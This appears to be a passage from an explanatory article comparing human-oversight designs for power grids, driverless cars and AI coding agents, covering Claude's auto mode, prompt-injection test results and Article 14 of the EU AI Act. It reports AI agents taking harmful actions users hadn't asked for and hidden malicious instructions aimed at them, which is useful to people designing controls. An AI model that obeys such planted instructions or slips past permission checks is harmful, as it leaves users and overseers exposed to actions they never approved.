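Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Users chose their own mode in both comparisons, so differences in their skill or tasks could explain part of the gaps.

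In an outside test of hidden malicious instructions, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

All these results come from coding. A payment or an email has no equivalent of version control, and users may be more attentive when their own money is involved. Yan's experiment with permission policies included purchases and messages, but only in a scripted simulation.

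### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to decide not to use a system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the context, and must help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

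The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a design that lets a person object to actions or interrupt them could also comply. A stop button that only cut power to a flying drone probably wouldn't comply, because the drone would fall. The article also doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch harmful actions, so a control room could meet the requirement for an override even if its operators approve almost everything.

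These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the chapter that contains Article 14. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

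An AI system that serves as a safety component in electricity supply falls under Annex III, so the December 2027 date applies to it. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to EU vehicle-approval law. Future rules under that law must take Article 14's requirements into account. A general coding agent usually isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants.

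### Why the three designs differ

| | Power grid | Driverless car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Minutes in an emergency, up to a day when planning | Seconds while moving, longer once stopped | Usually as long as the user needs |
| Can people undo the action? | Switching, often; a blackout's effects, no | A detour, yes; a collision, no | Tracked edits, yes; payments, sent messages and many deletions, often not |
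| Fallback without an answer | Poor: an overload can spread | Fairly good: the car can usually stop safely | Good: the command simply waits |
| Resulting design | Early warnings and several options for the operator | The vehicle drives and a person advises | An automatic check blocks risky actions and the agent tries again |

If grid operators reject every proposal, the original problem remains. They therefore need warning early enough to study alternatives, and a list of plans helps them more than a yes-or-no request. The competition's 35-minute target and GridOptions' day-ahead plans both provide this time. Requiring approval works for next-day planning, but fast failures require automatic protection that acts without waiting for approval.

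A person can't check each manoeuvre of a moving car in time, but the car can usually stop itself safely. Designers can therefore leave urgent decisions, such as braking and steering, to the software and have a person help interpret unusual scenes, preferably once the car has stopped. Because stopping can also cause harm, Tesla and Waymo have built ways for staff to move a stranded car slowly.

A coding agent can usually recover from a mistaken rejection with one retry, so the designer can use a cautious automatic check. Edits that the user can undo don't need advance approval. Human review is best reserved for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file. Some software tasks are more like grid control, however. If an agent is repairing a failed hospital server, blocking its command leaves the server down, so the system needs a tested backup or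 someone ready to respond.
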